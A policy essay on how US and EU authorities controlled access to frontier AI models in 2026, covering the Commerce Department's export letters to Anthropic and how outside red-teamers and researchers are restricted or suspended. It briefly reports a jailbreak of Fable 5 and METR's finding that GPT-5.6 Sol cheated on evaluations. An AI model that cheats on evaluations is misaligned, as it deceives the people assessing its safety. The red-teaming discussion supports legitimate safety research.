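Before June 2026, developers of frontier models largely decided who could use them and when. The US and British governments tested some models before release, but only with the developer's agreement. In June the US government began to set terms of access. It invited developers to submit models for review, and ten days later it ordered one developer to obtain export licences.

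### A voluntary review of up to 30 days

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design, with AI developers, a review process for "covered frontier models", meaning models whose skill at cyberattacks passes a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models qualify, with the help of a classified benchmark.

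A developer can first ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government can also choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure get the model early.

Under the order's text, the 30-day period comes before the first outside customers get access, although some accounts describe it as a review before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the stage with trusted partners may last, so a developer that takes part could wait much longer than 30 days to reach the public. Thirty calendar days contain about 21 weekdays, close to the EU Code's example of 20 business days for an evaluation. However, the order's figure is a maximum, so it doesn't guarantee government testers any minimum time.

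Section 3(c) of the order rules out using the review as the basis for a mandatory licensing or permit system. That restriction applies only to section 3. Another clause preserves departments' existing legal powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them before the voluntary process existed.

### Eighteen days of export controls

The dispute began with a report of a jailbreak. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), an Amazon researcher had found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive told officials about it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration believes Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

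On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its counterpart without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic would need an export licence "until further notice" to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to a law-firm article on Mondaq (2026).

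Press accounts differ on whether Lutnick gave a reason. Bloomberg reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters, which also saw the letter, reported that he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald, 2026). The two accounts are compatible if Lutnick named a legal category of risk without giving evidence about these particular models. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details.

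Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak, which it described as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, adds that at least one security researcher who saw the work called it defensive research. He also mentions a single-source report that officials were worried about a China-linked group with access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with it. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the government was responding to a new danger or to an ability that was already widely available.

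Anthropic complied on 12 June by switching off both models for all customers. On 26 June, Lutnick partly lifted the restriction. Anthropic no longer needed an export licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex to his second letter, to those organisations' foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction.

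On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls on both models (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). By then, neither he nor Anthropic had publicly explained which change to the model or its safeguards, if any, had led the department to lift the controls.

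### OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 Sol

On the day Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models to a small group of customers. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the government the models' capabilities beforehand and was limiting the release at the government's request. Bloomberg counted 20 partners with access through Amazon's cloud service, according to The Stack.

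OpenAI described these as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* called them government-approved, which implies that officials could reject a partner. They may have had no such power if OpenAI only shared the list with them. OpenAI's wording is the better evidence of what it was willing to confirm, but it had just limited a release at the government's request, so it was unlikely to keep a partner the government objected to.

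The government asked for the limit even though OpenAI had rated Sol below its Critical threshold for cyber. OpenAI used the preview to test whether its safeguards interrupted legitimate work. But it objected that limiting access this way keeps the best tools from users, defenders and foreign partners, and said the practice should not become the long-term default. OpenAI released Sol to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

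The table shows who could use each model during these weeks.

| Period in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the order of 12 June | The public | Approved organisations | Not yet released |
| 12 to 25 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | Organisations on the government's list | A small group of partners |
| 1 to 8 July | The public, as Anthropic restored service | US organisations restored on 26 June, with wider access under discussion | The same small group |

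Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the source for the July entry on Mythos 5, reports that Anthropic was still working with the government to expand access through Project Glasswing. So the government still influenced who got the model after the legal controls ended.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets the department tell a company that it needs an export licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Such a notice, which lawyers call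 an "is informed" letter, binds only the company that receives it, and the department can issue one without first making a general rule.

Both grounds require an export. When a person in Toronto sends a prompt to a hosted model, the weights stay on a server that is typically in the United States, and only text crosses the border. Phillips-Robins (2026), in *Why Commerce’s Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed*, argues that there is therefore no export for the department to restrict. Three department opinions on cloud software, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, support this argument and were still on its website in the summer of 2026. Congress is also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the department authority over remote access. The Act would be unnecessary if the department already had that authority.

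The department's best argument probably rests on "deemed exports". Under US law, showing controlled technical information to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in the United States. As Reddie explains, the department would have to treat access to an AI capability as similar to receiving controlled technical knowledge. The comparison is plausible when a model explains how to build something that export law already controls, but the letter covered every use, including those where the comparison is much weaker, such as correcting someone's grammar.

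Mayer Brown suggests a narrower reading, that the department was concerned with what these models can produce for an attacker and was not claiming authority over AI models in general. On that reading, a licence requirement limited to dangerous functions would have been enough. The letter's worldwide scope is another difficulty, because it covered Canadians and Britons, while section 744.22 is tied to particular countries, including China and Russia.

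Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian employees lost access to Fable 5, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. The controls have ended, so a court may have little to decide. If so, the question of the department's authority will stay open until the department sends another letter or Congress passes the bill.

Reddie notes that open-weight models have so far avoided export restrictions because nobody can contain their distribution after publication. A foreign user could therefore download and keep a less capable open-weight model, but could not query a more capable hosted one for 18 days.

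### Why a narrow order became a general shutdown

CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic's systems could separate users by account, organisation and the model they had permission to use, but not by nationality. A developer can only restrict access for groups of users it can tell apart, so an order aimed at foreigners also removed access from Americans.

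Checking a user's nationality is harder than checking their location. A developer can estimate location from a network address, although users can disguise it. The address does not reveal nationality, since a French engineer in Boston and her American colleague have similar addresses. When people use a model through another company's product, as many do, the developer may know only which company it is.

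Even a good nationality check might not have satisfied the order. If a model had 400,000 users who were foreign nationals and the check correctly identified 99% of them, the other 4,000 would keep their access. A company that faces criminal penalties for allowing any foreign user may reasonably prefer to switch the model off.

The letter of 26 June worked because Lutnick listed organisations and included their foreign employees, so Anthropic did not have to check any employee's nationality. As a result, Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5, although it was the more dangerous model. Anthropic had vetted Mythos 5's users and knew which organisations they worked for, whereas anyone could use Fable 5.

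The article on Mondaq reports that Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship and nationality data. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note, advises companies to consider whether they need such controls. Collecting this data from everyone would be intrusive and create a valuable target for thieves. A developer could instead check nationality only in its most restricted tiers, where it already asks for identity documents, and record the country and organisation for other accounts. It could then respond to most orders by closing one tier or one region.

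Access grants should also cover what happens if a government order interrupts access. If one of the four employees named in the invented grant to a testing firm were Canadian, she would have lost access at once under the June letter. Anthropic's shutdown would have cut off all four. A clause that pauses the access window and adds back the lost days when access resumes would protect the evaluation. The government could also have limited its own restriction. The June letter applied until further notice, and the department did not have to review it by any set date.

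### Who should choose the customers

There is a reasonable case for letting a government help decide who gets a dangerous model first. Officials may know from intelligence work which firms an adversary has broken into, and they have some responsibility for hospitals and power grids that will never be profitable AI customers. Trump's order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate. A developer choosing alone has a financial reason to favour its largest customers. Anthropic itself accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases if they use a transparent process set by statute.

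Hoefer distinguishes two grounds for restricting a model. Under an incremental-risk approach, the government acts only if the model lets an adversary do materially more than existing models would. Under a capability-based approach, it acts whenever the model has a sensitive ability, whatever else is available. The incremental-risk approach avoids pointless restrictions, and Anthropic relied on it to defend Fable 5. But nobody can recall an ability after it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. The capability-based approach is also easier to administer, because officials need to test only one model, but it could cover nearly every frontier model.

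Critics worry more about the pressure the government can apply than about its having a role. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a think tank often critical of Trump, calls the US review voluntary in name only. The newsletter writer hightechir explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that taking part becomes a commercial advantage because the government helps choose who gets early access. The benchmark is also classified, so a developer must approach the government to learn whether its model is covered. The writer also raises the opposite possibility, that the review becomes irrelevant because nothing forces anyone to join.

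The events of June make the first outcome more likely. Every developer had just watched the government take a competitor's main product off the market within hours, and a company that has seen this will find it hard to decline a "request". Even if the government's choices are good, this leaves a customer who is left off a list with no published standard to appeal to, and a foreign customer with little political influence over the people who wrote the list. The case for government involvement would be considerably stronger if officials published their criteria, gave reasons to those they refused and set an end date for each restriction.

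### European powers and voluntary testing

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents are not enough to show whether the model complies or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can require access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and must state its reasons and a deadline. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability on the EU market, or withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

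The Act does not require the Commission's approval before release. Its restrictions are also easier for developers to apply, because they cover a market rather than a nationality. A company can stop selling in the EU without checking users' citizenship, though some users would disguise their location. Because the powers are so new, no one knows how quickly the Commission would use them in an emergency. Its duty to give reasons could make its action slower than a letter from Lutnick.

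Britain's AISI and its US counterpart CAISI test models by agreement with developers. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Such agreements can give testers deep access. AISI, for example, has worked with OpenAI's classifiers switched off. But the developer can decline, and it largely controls how long testers have access.

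| Arrangement | Can the developer refuse? | When it applies | Power over customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US review under the June order | Yes, formally | For up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Government helps choose the first partners |
| US export-control letter | No | Whenever the Commerce Department sends one | Government can require an export licence for each foreign user |
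| EU AI Act | Not without risking a fine | After a reasoned request from the Commission | Commission can restrict or end availability in the EU |
| AISI and CAISI agreements | Yes | Usually before release, for a period agreed with the developer | None |

Voluntary testing also didn't protect Anthropic in June. In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards, and no one had found a universal jailbreak. Hoefer argues that the government can assess models but lacks a published standard that links particular findings to particular restrictions. Without one, a developer can't tell from test results whether it may release a model or what it must change.

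### The US framework in December 2026

The administration finished the voluntary framework by 3 August, about two months after the order. An official confirmed this to reporters but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Wang reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) that the testing metrics and starting date were also secret.

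The framework's text was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to the text, or whether participating developers may still share models with foreign governments. The last point could decide whether AISI continues to test American models before release. The text appears to have remained unpublished as of early December.

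The US government has published more about safety inside AI companies than about access to their models. On 16 October the standards agency NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) reports that the practices include least-privilege access, single-use infrastructure and a risk assessment before each training run or evaluation. It refers to NIST's testing centre by a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

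On 3 December, officials met six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that had signed a separate accord on internal controls. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An auditor could check whether a company follows its own access rules, but none of the milestones announced that day covers who may use a model or how long a government review may last.

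Legislators have proposed firmer rules. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, reported on 20 November that California had proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, and that Representative Lori Trahan had released an updated FRONTIER Act in Congress, which would set a federal minimum for AI legislation. Until a law or the framework's text defines the threshold, a developer planning a US release has to ask the government whether its model is covered, and cannot tell its customers in advance how long the answer will delay them.

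## How restrictions affect researchers without an agreement

Many people who test frontier models have no agreement with the developer. Academics, journalists and small groups open an ordinary account and work with whatever it allows. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists flaws that such outsiders found in released models, from weaknesses in less widely spoken languages to ways of removing a model's safety training through the developer's own fine-tuning service. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists among the strengths of such testing its scale, since thousands of people are willing to do it, and its independence from the company.

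### What an ordinary account leaves out

When a request fails on an ordinary account, the researcher often cannot tell why. Longpre and colleagues give three possibilities: a filter caught the prompt, the model declined, or the user interface cut the answer short. Anthropic's Fable 5 adds a fourth, because its classifiers may have passed the request to an older model. A researcher can discard those answers, but still cannot find out what Fable 5 would have written. This is a serious problem for someone studying what the model could do for an attacker who got past the classifiers, though not for someone studying how the product treats the public.

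Other studies need functions that the account does not include. For *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, a report supported by the Mozilla Foundation, Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) reviewed six developers' public documents and interviewed researchers. Outsiders could send prompts and do some fine-tuning through many developers' APIs, but they often could not get the base model (the version before safety training), a family of related models that differ only in size or training, or the filters around a deployed model. Without the base model, a researcher cannot measure how much safety training changed the model.

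One academic told Bucknall and Trager that a project on how models behave after fine-tuning was impossible without a practical way to fine-tune one. The largest open models were not a substitute at the time because fine-tuning them was too expensive and complicated. Seven of the 12 interviewees mentioned abilities that appear only in the largest models, which outsiders could study only through the developer's interface. Even simple tests can be expensive, because a statistically sound result can take thousands of paid requests.

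Open-weight models have since filled part of this gap. In 2023, one interviewee called the best downloadable models "borderline viable" for studying advanced behaviour. By mid-2026, AISI found them only four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads* describes a security consultant, Matt Brown, who used the open-weight GLM-5.3 to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor on his propane tank. He said overcautious safeguards on commercial models were pushing him towards his own hardware. But researchers cannot use an open-weight model to test whether the filters on another company's closed product work, and closed products have the most users.

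### Models that change or disappear

Researchers using a hosted model also depend on the developer to tell them which model is answering. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to training with human feedback, but learned after publication that the model had probably never had that training, which invalidated the explanation but not the observations. In another study, researchers gave up comparing two OpenAI model families because they could not establish whether both started from the same base model.

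Developers can also alter a system without changing the model. Harrington and Vermeulen cite the image generators Dall-E and Gemini, which added hidden text to users' prompts to make the people in the pictures more diverse. Researchers who measured bias in those images were therefore measuring the effect of the hidden text as well as the model.

Suppose a researcher finds in March that 60 of 200 jailbreak attempts succeed, and a colleague who repeats the test in June gets 30. The drop is too large to be chance. The developer may have retrained the model, added a filter or blocked those particular prompts after reading the March paper. Retraining would probably make the model safer against new attacks, while blocking the prompts would not, but outside researchers can't tell which the developer did.

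If the developer has retired the March model by June, nobody can run the comparison. Harrington and Vermeulen found some good practice. Google offered stable versions of Gemini and published each one's end date, and Cohere's documentation explained how to see which version was running. Their discussion of versioning gives no example of a study ruined by a model's retirement, so it is hard to say how often this happens. The risk should worry researchers more now that developers replace models within months. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and its successor in November, and a paper can easily take longer than that to be published.

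### Suspended accounts and forbidden tests

The best-documented suspensions are from Midjourney. The artist Reid Southen, writing with Gary Marcus, showed that the company's image generator could produce images closely resembling copyrighted films, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended his accounts without warning or explanation. He lost the money he had paid each time, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses made it harder to open another account. Southen is also a co-author of Longpre and colleagues' review, which reports further suspensions of researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection but withholds most details to protect the people involved, so outsiders cannot check or count those cases.

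The review covered seven companies' policies. Nearly all the terms of use banned the tests that safety researchers most want to run, such as jailbreaking a model or getting it to produce abusive material. Midjourney threatened to make users who knowingly infringed copyright pay legal costs, and Meta's licence for Llama 2 ended a user's rights if the model's outputs became part of an intellectual property lawsuit.

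*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford policy brief based on the same review, also covers some changes that companies had made by February 2025. The table combines the review and the brief.

| Company | Protection for people who test its models | Gave reasons for enforcement | Appeals process found |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, later some research on model safety | No | Yes |
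| Anthropic | Security research, with Anthropic the sole judge of good faith; later a reward for universal jailbreaks | No | No |
| Google | Rewards for security flaws; reviewers disagree about legal protection | Yes | No |
| Meta | Security research, with Meta the sole judge of good faith | No | No |
| Cohere | Permission for stress tests and attacks, without an explicit legal promise | No | No |
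| Inflection | None | Yes | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |

Klyman and colleagues say Google offers legal protection for security research, while Harrington and Vermeulen found an explicit promise of such protection only at OpenAI and Anthropic. If specialists read the same policies differently, a doctoral student deciding whether to risk losing an account will probably not interpret them more reliably.

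The legal position was also unclear. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and Longpre and colleagues feared that a developer might use it against someone who jailbreaks a model. Harrington and Vermeulen thought the risk was smaller. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person entitled to use a database does not break this law by using it for an improper purpose. By that reasoning, a researcher who prompts a model through a paid account has arguably only broken a contract. However, the Court left open whether a person must get past a technical barrier to break the law, and a jailbreak at least resembles doing so. OpenAI had also argued that the *New York Times* hacked ChatGPT while researching its copyright lawsuit against the company.

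These policies are no longer current, and later evidence on what companies permit is incomplete. In 2026, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks in Fable 5, so it welcomes at least some testing of its safeguards. The vetted cyber tiers at both companies accept individuals, but they are meant for people who use a model to defend other software and don't include permission to test the model's own safeguards.

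One suspension shows how unclear the limits still are. On 23 October 2026, OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher known as log4j, about two days after log4j posted about taking control of a Samsung television at home. In its email, OpenAI gave "Cyber Abuse" as the violation but did not identify a particular activity, according to the Vietnamese report *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (CafeF, 2026). log4j had used OpenAI's tools on the television, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cybersecurity bounty hunter says Samsung TVs use AI to record audio*, but denied using them to find or exploit security flaws. IBTimes UK found no evidence that the television work caused the ban.

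An OpenAI engineer, Tarun Gogineni, then said that Codex, its coding tool, does not prohibit reverse engineering and that such blocks were largely accidental. 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026) reports that OpenAI restored the account after 11 days and apologised by email for having "incorrectly deactivated" it. The email did not mention reverse engineering or any change of policy.

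log4j was using the model as a tool and was not testing it, but a researcher who tests safeguards sends prompts that look much worse. Eleven days is also more than a third of the four weeks that the EU Code's example of a 20-business-day evaluation would take. Other users told CafeF's readers and log4j's followers very different stories about appeals: one received a form rejection in under an hour, and another got an account back about 20 minutes after repeated appeals. Nobody has verified these accounts, and CafeF notes that OpenAI had published no figures on similar suspensions.

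Publicity may speed up a review. Mint's *Anthropic blocks OpenClaw's founder from accessing Claude AI, reverses decision in hours* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic suspended Peter Steinberger, the creator of the popular agent platform OpenClaw, over "suspicious signals" and restored his access within hours of his public complaint. The evidence is too limited to prove the point, but a student with no following has reason to expect a longer wait.

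### Questions that go unasked

A developer that runs a research access programme chooses who gets access, which can shape what the public learns even if the developer never censors a result. It may prefer applicants whose questions match its own priorities. Harrington and Vermeulen found that before release, Anthropic and Inflection had invited outside experts mainly in fields the companies already considered risky, such as biosecurity. Applicants may also choose questions less likely to displease the developer, because they will need access again next year.

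Restrictions are likely to affect copyright research because its findings may become evidence against the developer in court. By contrast, a developer can cite a test for dangerous biological knowledge as proof of its care. Midjourney's terms and the Llama 2 licence both discouraged work that could lead to a copyright lawsuit.

Longpre and colleagues report that researchers had a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees improved their chances of getting into its programmes. Some researchers without such contacts received no reply. Others chose milder tests over ones they thought important, such as testing text attacks instead of more disturbing images, or shared serious findings only with friends. These observations come from informal conversations among the reviewers and their colleagues, many of whom were campaigning for better access. They also leave out everyone who gave up before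 starting, so they could overstate or understate the problem.

METR has published unwelcome findings about OpenAI's models, including GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, so selection does not always produce timid evaluators. But METR has a reputation and its own funding. A small group that depends on one company's free credits risks far more by offending it. A fair test of the effect of selection would compare the proposals that a programme rejected with those it accepted. Only the developer can do this unless it lets someone else see the applications.

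### The developers' reply

Developers say they cannot open permissive models to everyone who claims to be a researcher, because attackers would make the same claim. Anthropic's experience in biology supports this argument. *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* (Tom's Guide), drawing on the *New York Times*, reports that the company closed several accounts in 2026. In one case, a scientist wanted help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study how it spreads and evades immunity. Such work can have a legitimate purpose, and Anthropic said it could not tell whether the researchers meant harm. It acted because they had also hidden their location and the purpose of their work.

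A rough calculation shows why both sides have a point. Suppose the invented public tier from earlier, with 100 malicious users among a million accounts, also has 300 researchers who send similar prompts to test the safeguards. If monitoring catches 90% of each group, the developer suspends 90 attackers and 270 researchers, so three out of four suspensions are mistakes. If the developer spares anyone who claims to be a researcher, all 100 attackers can avoid suspension by making the same claim. If it instead reviews appeals carefully, and the review clears 95% of the suspended researchers but also wrongly clears about 10% of the suspended attackers, about 257 researchers and nine attackers get their accounts back.

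Nine attackers may be too many if their accounts give them an unfiltered model that writes exploits. But if the accounts give them only the ordinary product with every safeguard running, they regain only what they could have had by opening new accounts. The developers' reply is therefore a strong argument against giving strangers a helpful-only model, but a weak one against protecting people who test the public version. Suspending an honest tester also leaves the jailbreak in place for the next person who finds it.

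### Whether the gap is growing

Bucknall and Trager's count of papers by type of access is the best measurement of the gap between insiders and outsiders. They counted only once, in April 2023, so the count can't show whether the gap is widening, as people who work on access often say it is.

Since then, evaluators with agreements have gained access, while holders of ordinary accounts have lost some on the most sensitive subjects. AISI has tested models without classifiers, and METR has had staff-level access at Anthropic. For ordinary accounts, Fable 5 diverts most biology questions, and OpenAI made GPT-6.2 Astra refuse more cyber requests than its predecessor. In 2024 OpenAI's API still showed the raw scores behind the five most likely next tokens, but in 2026 Charnock and colleagues listed log-probabilities among the features it had previously offered.

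Anyone with suitable hardware can now inspect and retrain an open-weight model only months behind the frontier. Outsiders may therefore have more to study than they did in 2023, even though they see less of the newest closed models. The claim that restrictions hinder outside research is well supported for work on the dangerous capabilities of closed models, where the gap in access between ordinary and evaluator accounts has widened, but it is unproven for AI safety research as a whole. Repeating Bucknall and Trager's count on papers from 2026 could settle much of the question.

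### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith and follow published rules. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for one in March 2024. Longpre and colleagues propose a legal and a technical safe harbour. Under the legal one, the company promises not to sue and treats the research as authorised. Under the technical one, it makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, reviews applications independently, offers appeals and reinstates anyone it wrongly suspended.

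In return, researchers would test only the systems that the rules cover, avoid harming users, respect privacy and report flaws promptly. They would normally keep the details of a flaw secret for an agreed period, often 90 days. Most of the judging happens afterwards. A person who breaks the rules loses the protection, so a criminal gains little by claiming it. Because protection depends on this judgment, the company must not be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were in 2024. Judging afterwards works less well for the technical part of the protection, because an attacker may already have what he wanted. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities or non-profit organisations vouch for researchers in advance, or that companies at least guarantee a transparent appeal.

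Safe harbours have limits even if companies keep every promise. A company can waive its own right to sue, but it cannot exempt researchers from criminal law, which in some places prohibits producing certain images even for research. Researchers protected from lawsuits also still face the same refusals and rate limits, and still have no access to the base model.

Companies have adopted parts of the idea. OpenAI extended its protection to some academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the review, and Anthropic introduced a reward for jailbreaks after the review was published. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs reward programmes for reporting flaws, published a standard text called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. It builds on HackerOne's 2022 version for ordinary software, which the company describes as widely adopted. It also draws on a 2022 Justice Department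 policy, which CyberScoop summarises as a promise not to prosecute good-faith security research. HackerOne's announcement is not evidence that any frontier developer has adopted the new text.

The same month, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) still recommended protecting researchers from both lawsuits and suspensions, and pointed out that developers could write this protection into their terms without waiting for a law. None of these works measures whether a safe harbour leads to more testing or better findings. A developer could provide a first measure with little effort by publishing how many researchers it suspends, how many appeal, how many it reinstates and how long that takes.

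### Early access and independent allocation

In December 2024 OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply to test its next frontier models before release. *Early access for safety testing* suggested that they build new evaluations or controlled demonstrations of how a reasoning model could cause serious harm, ideally in scenarios that were not possible with widely used models. Applications closed on 10 January 2025. The call was more open than a private invitation, but OpenAI still chose the participants, and it stressed that the programme did not replace its formal testing. The page does not give the number of places or any results, so it does not show whether participants found anything that OpenAI's regular testers had missed.

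Developers have also run programmes that give researchers free or cheaper use of the API. In 2024 Anthropic took about four weeks to review an application and OpenAI four to six. These credits address cost, but researchers who receive them can still be blocked by filters or have their accounts suspended.

For a few days in 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Cohere supplied models to a large public test at the hacker conference DEF CON, with high rate limits and an interface designed so that inappropriate prompts would not lead to bans. The organisers used secure laptops and set rules for disclosing flaws. Harrington and Vermeulen's account shows that competing developers can agree to such terms. However, the event was supervised and used 2023 models, and unsupervised testing of a model that can write exploits would be much riskier.

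Harrington and Vermeulen's most ambitious recommendation is an independently run access programme, which they expect would need legislation. Researchers would apply to a body outside the companies, which would check their identity and security, judge the proposal and tell the developer which functions to provide. Rejected applicants could no longer blame the company's commercial interests, and critics would not have to please the company to get access again. The EU's Digital Services Act already works this way for very large online platforms, where national regulators vet researchers who want data on systemic risks.

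A limited American version exists in the National AI Research Resource pilot, through which the National Science Foundation allocates computing and model credits donated by companies. The pilot served only researchers based in the United States. OpenAI gave $1.25 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and social effects. Anthropic also gave credits, but not for research on model safety, so a donor still ruled out a subject even though an independent body chose the researchers. A fully independent body would need its own budget and the power to require access. It would also become a target for impostors and thieves, like any organisation that can grant access to a restricted model.

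### Keeping old versions available

Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers keep a model available to researchers after newer ones replace it. Another team could then repeat a study, and anyone could check whether a reported flaw persists. Google's published end dates meet part of this need by letting researchers plan to finish their work before a model is withdrawn.

Running an old model takes hardware that a developer could use for paying customers. It can also be unsafe, because attackers have had longer to find its weaknesses and its safeguards may be worse than those of its successor. A developer could reduce both problems by closing the model to the public, storing the weights with the matching filters and system prompt, and running the model a few times a year for approved replications. Researchers can publish their prompts, settings, dates and complete outputs where it is safe,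 so that others can recheck the analysis even if they can't rerun the model. Only open weights make a model permanently available for study, but the developer can then no longer limit who uses it.
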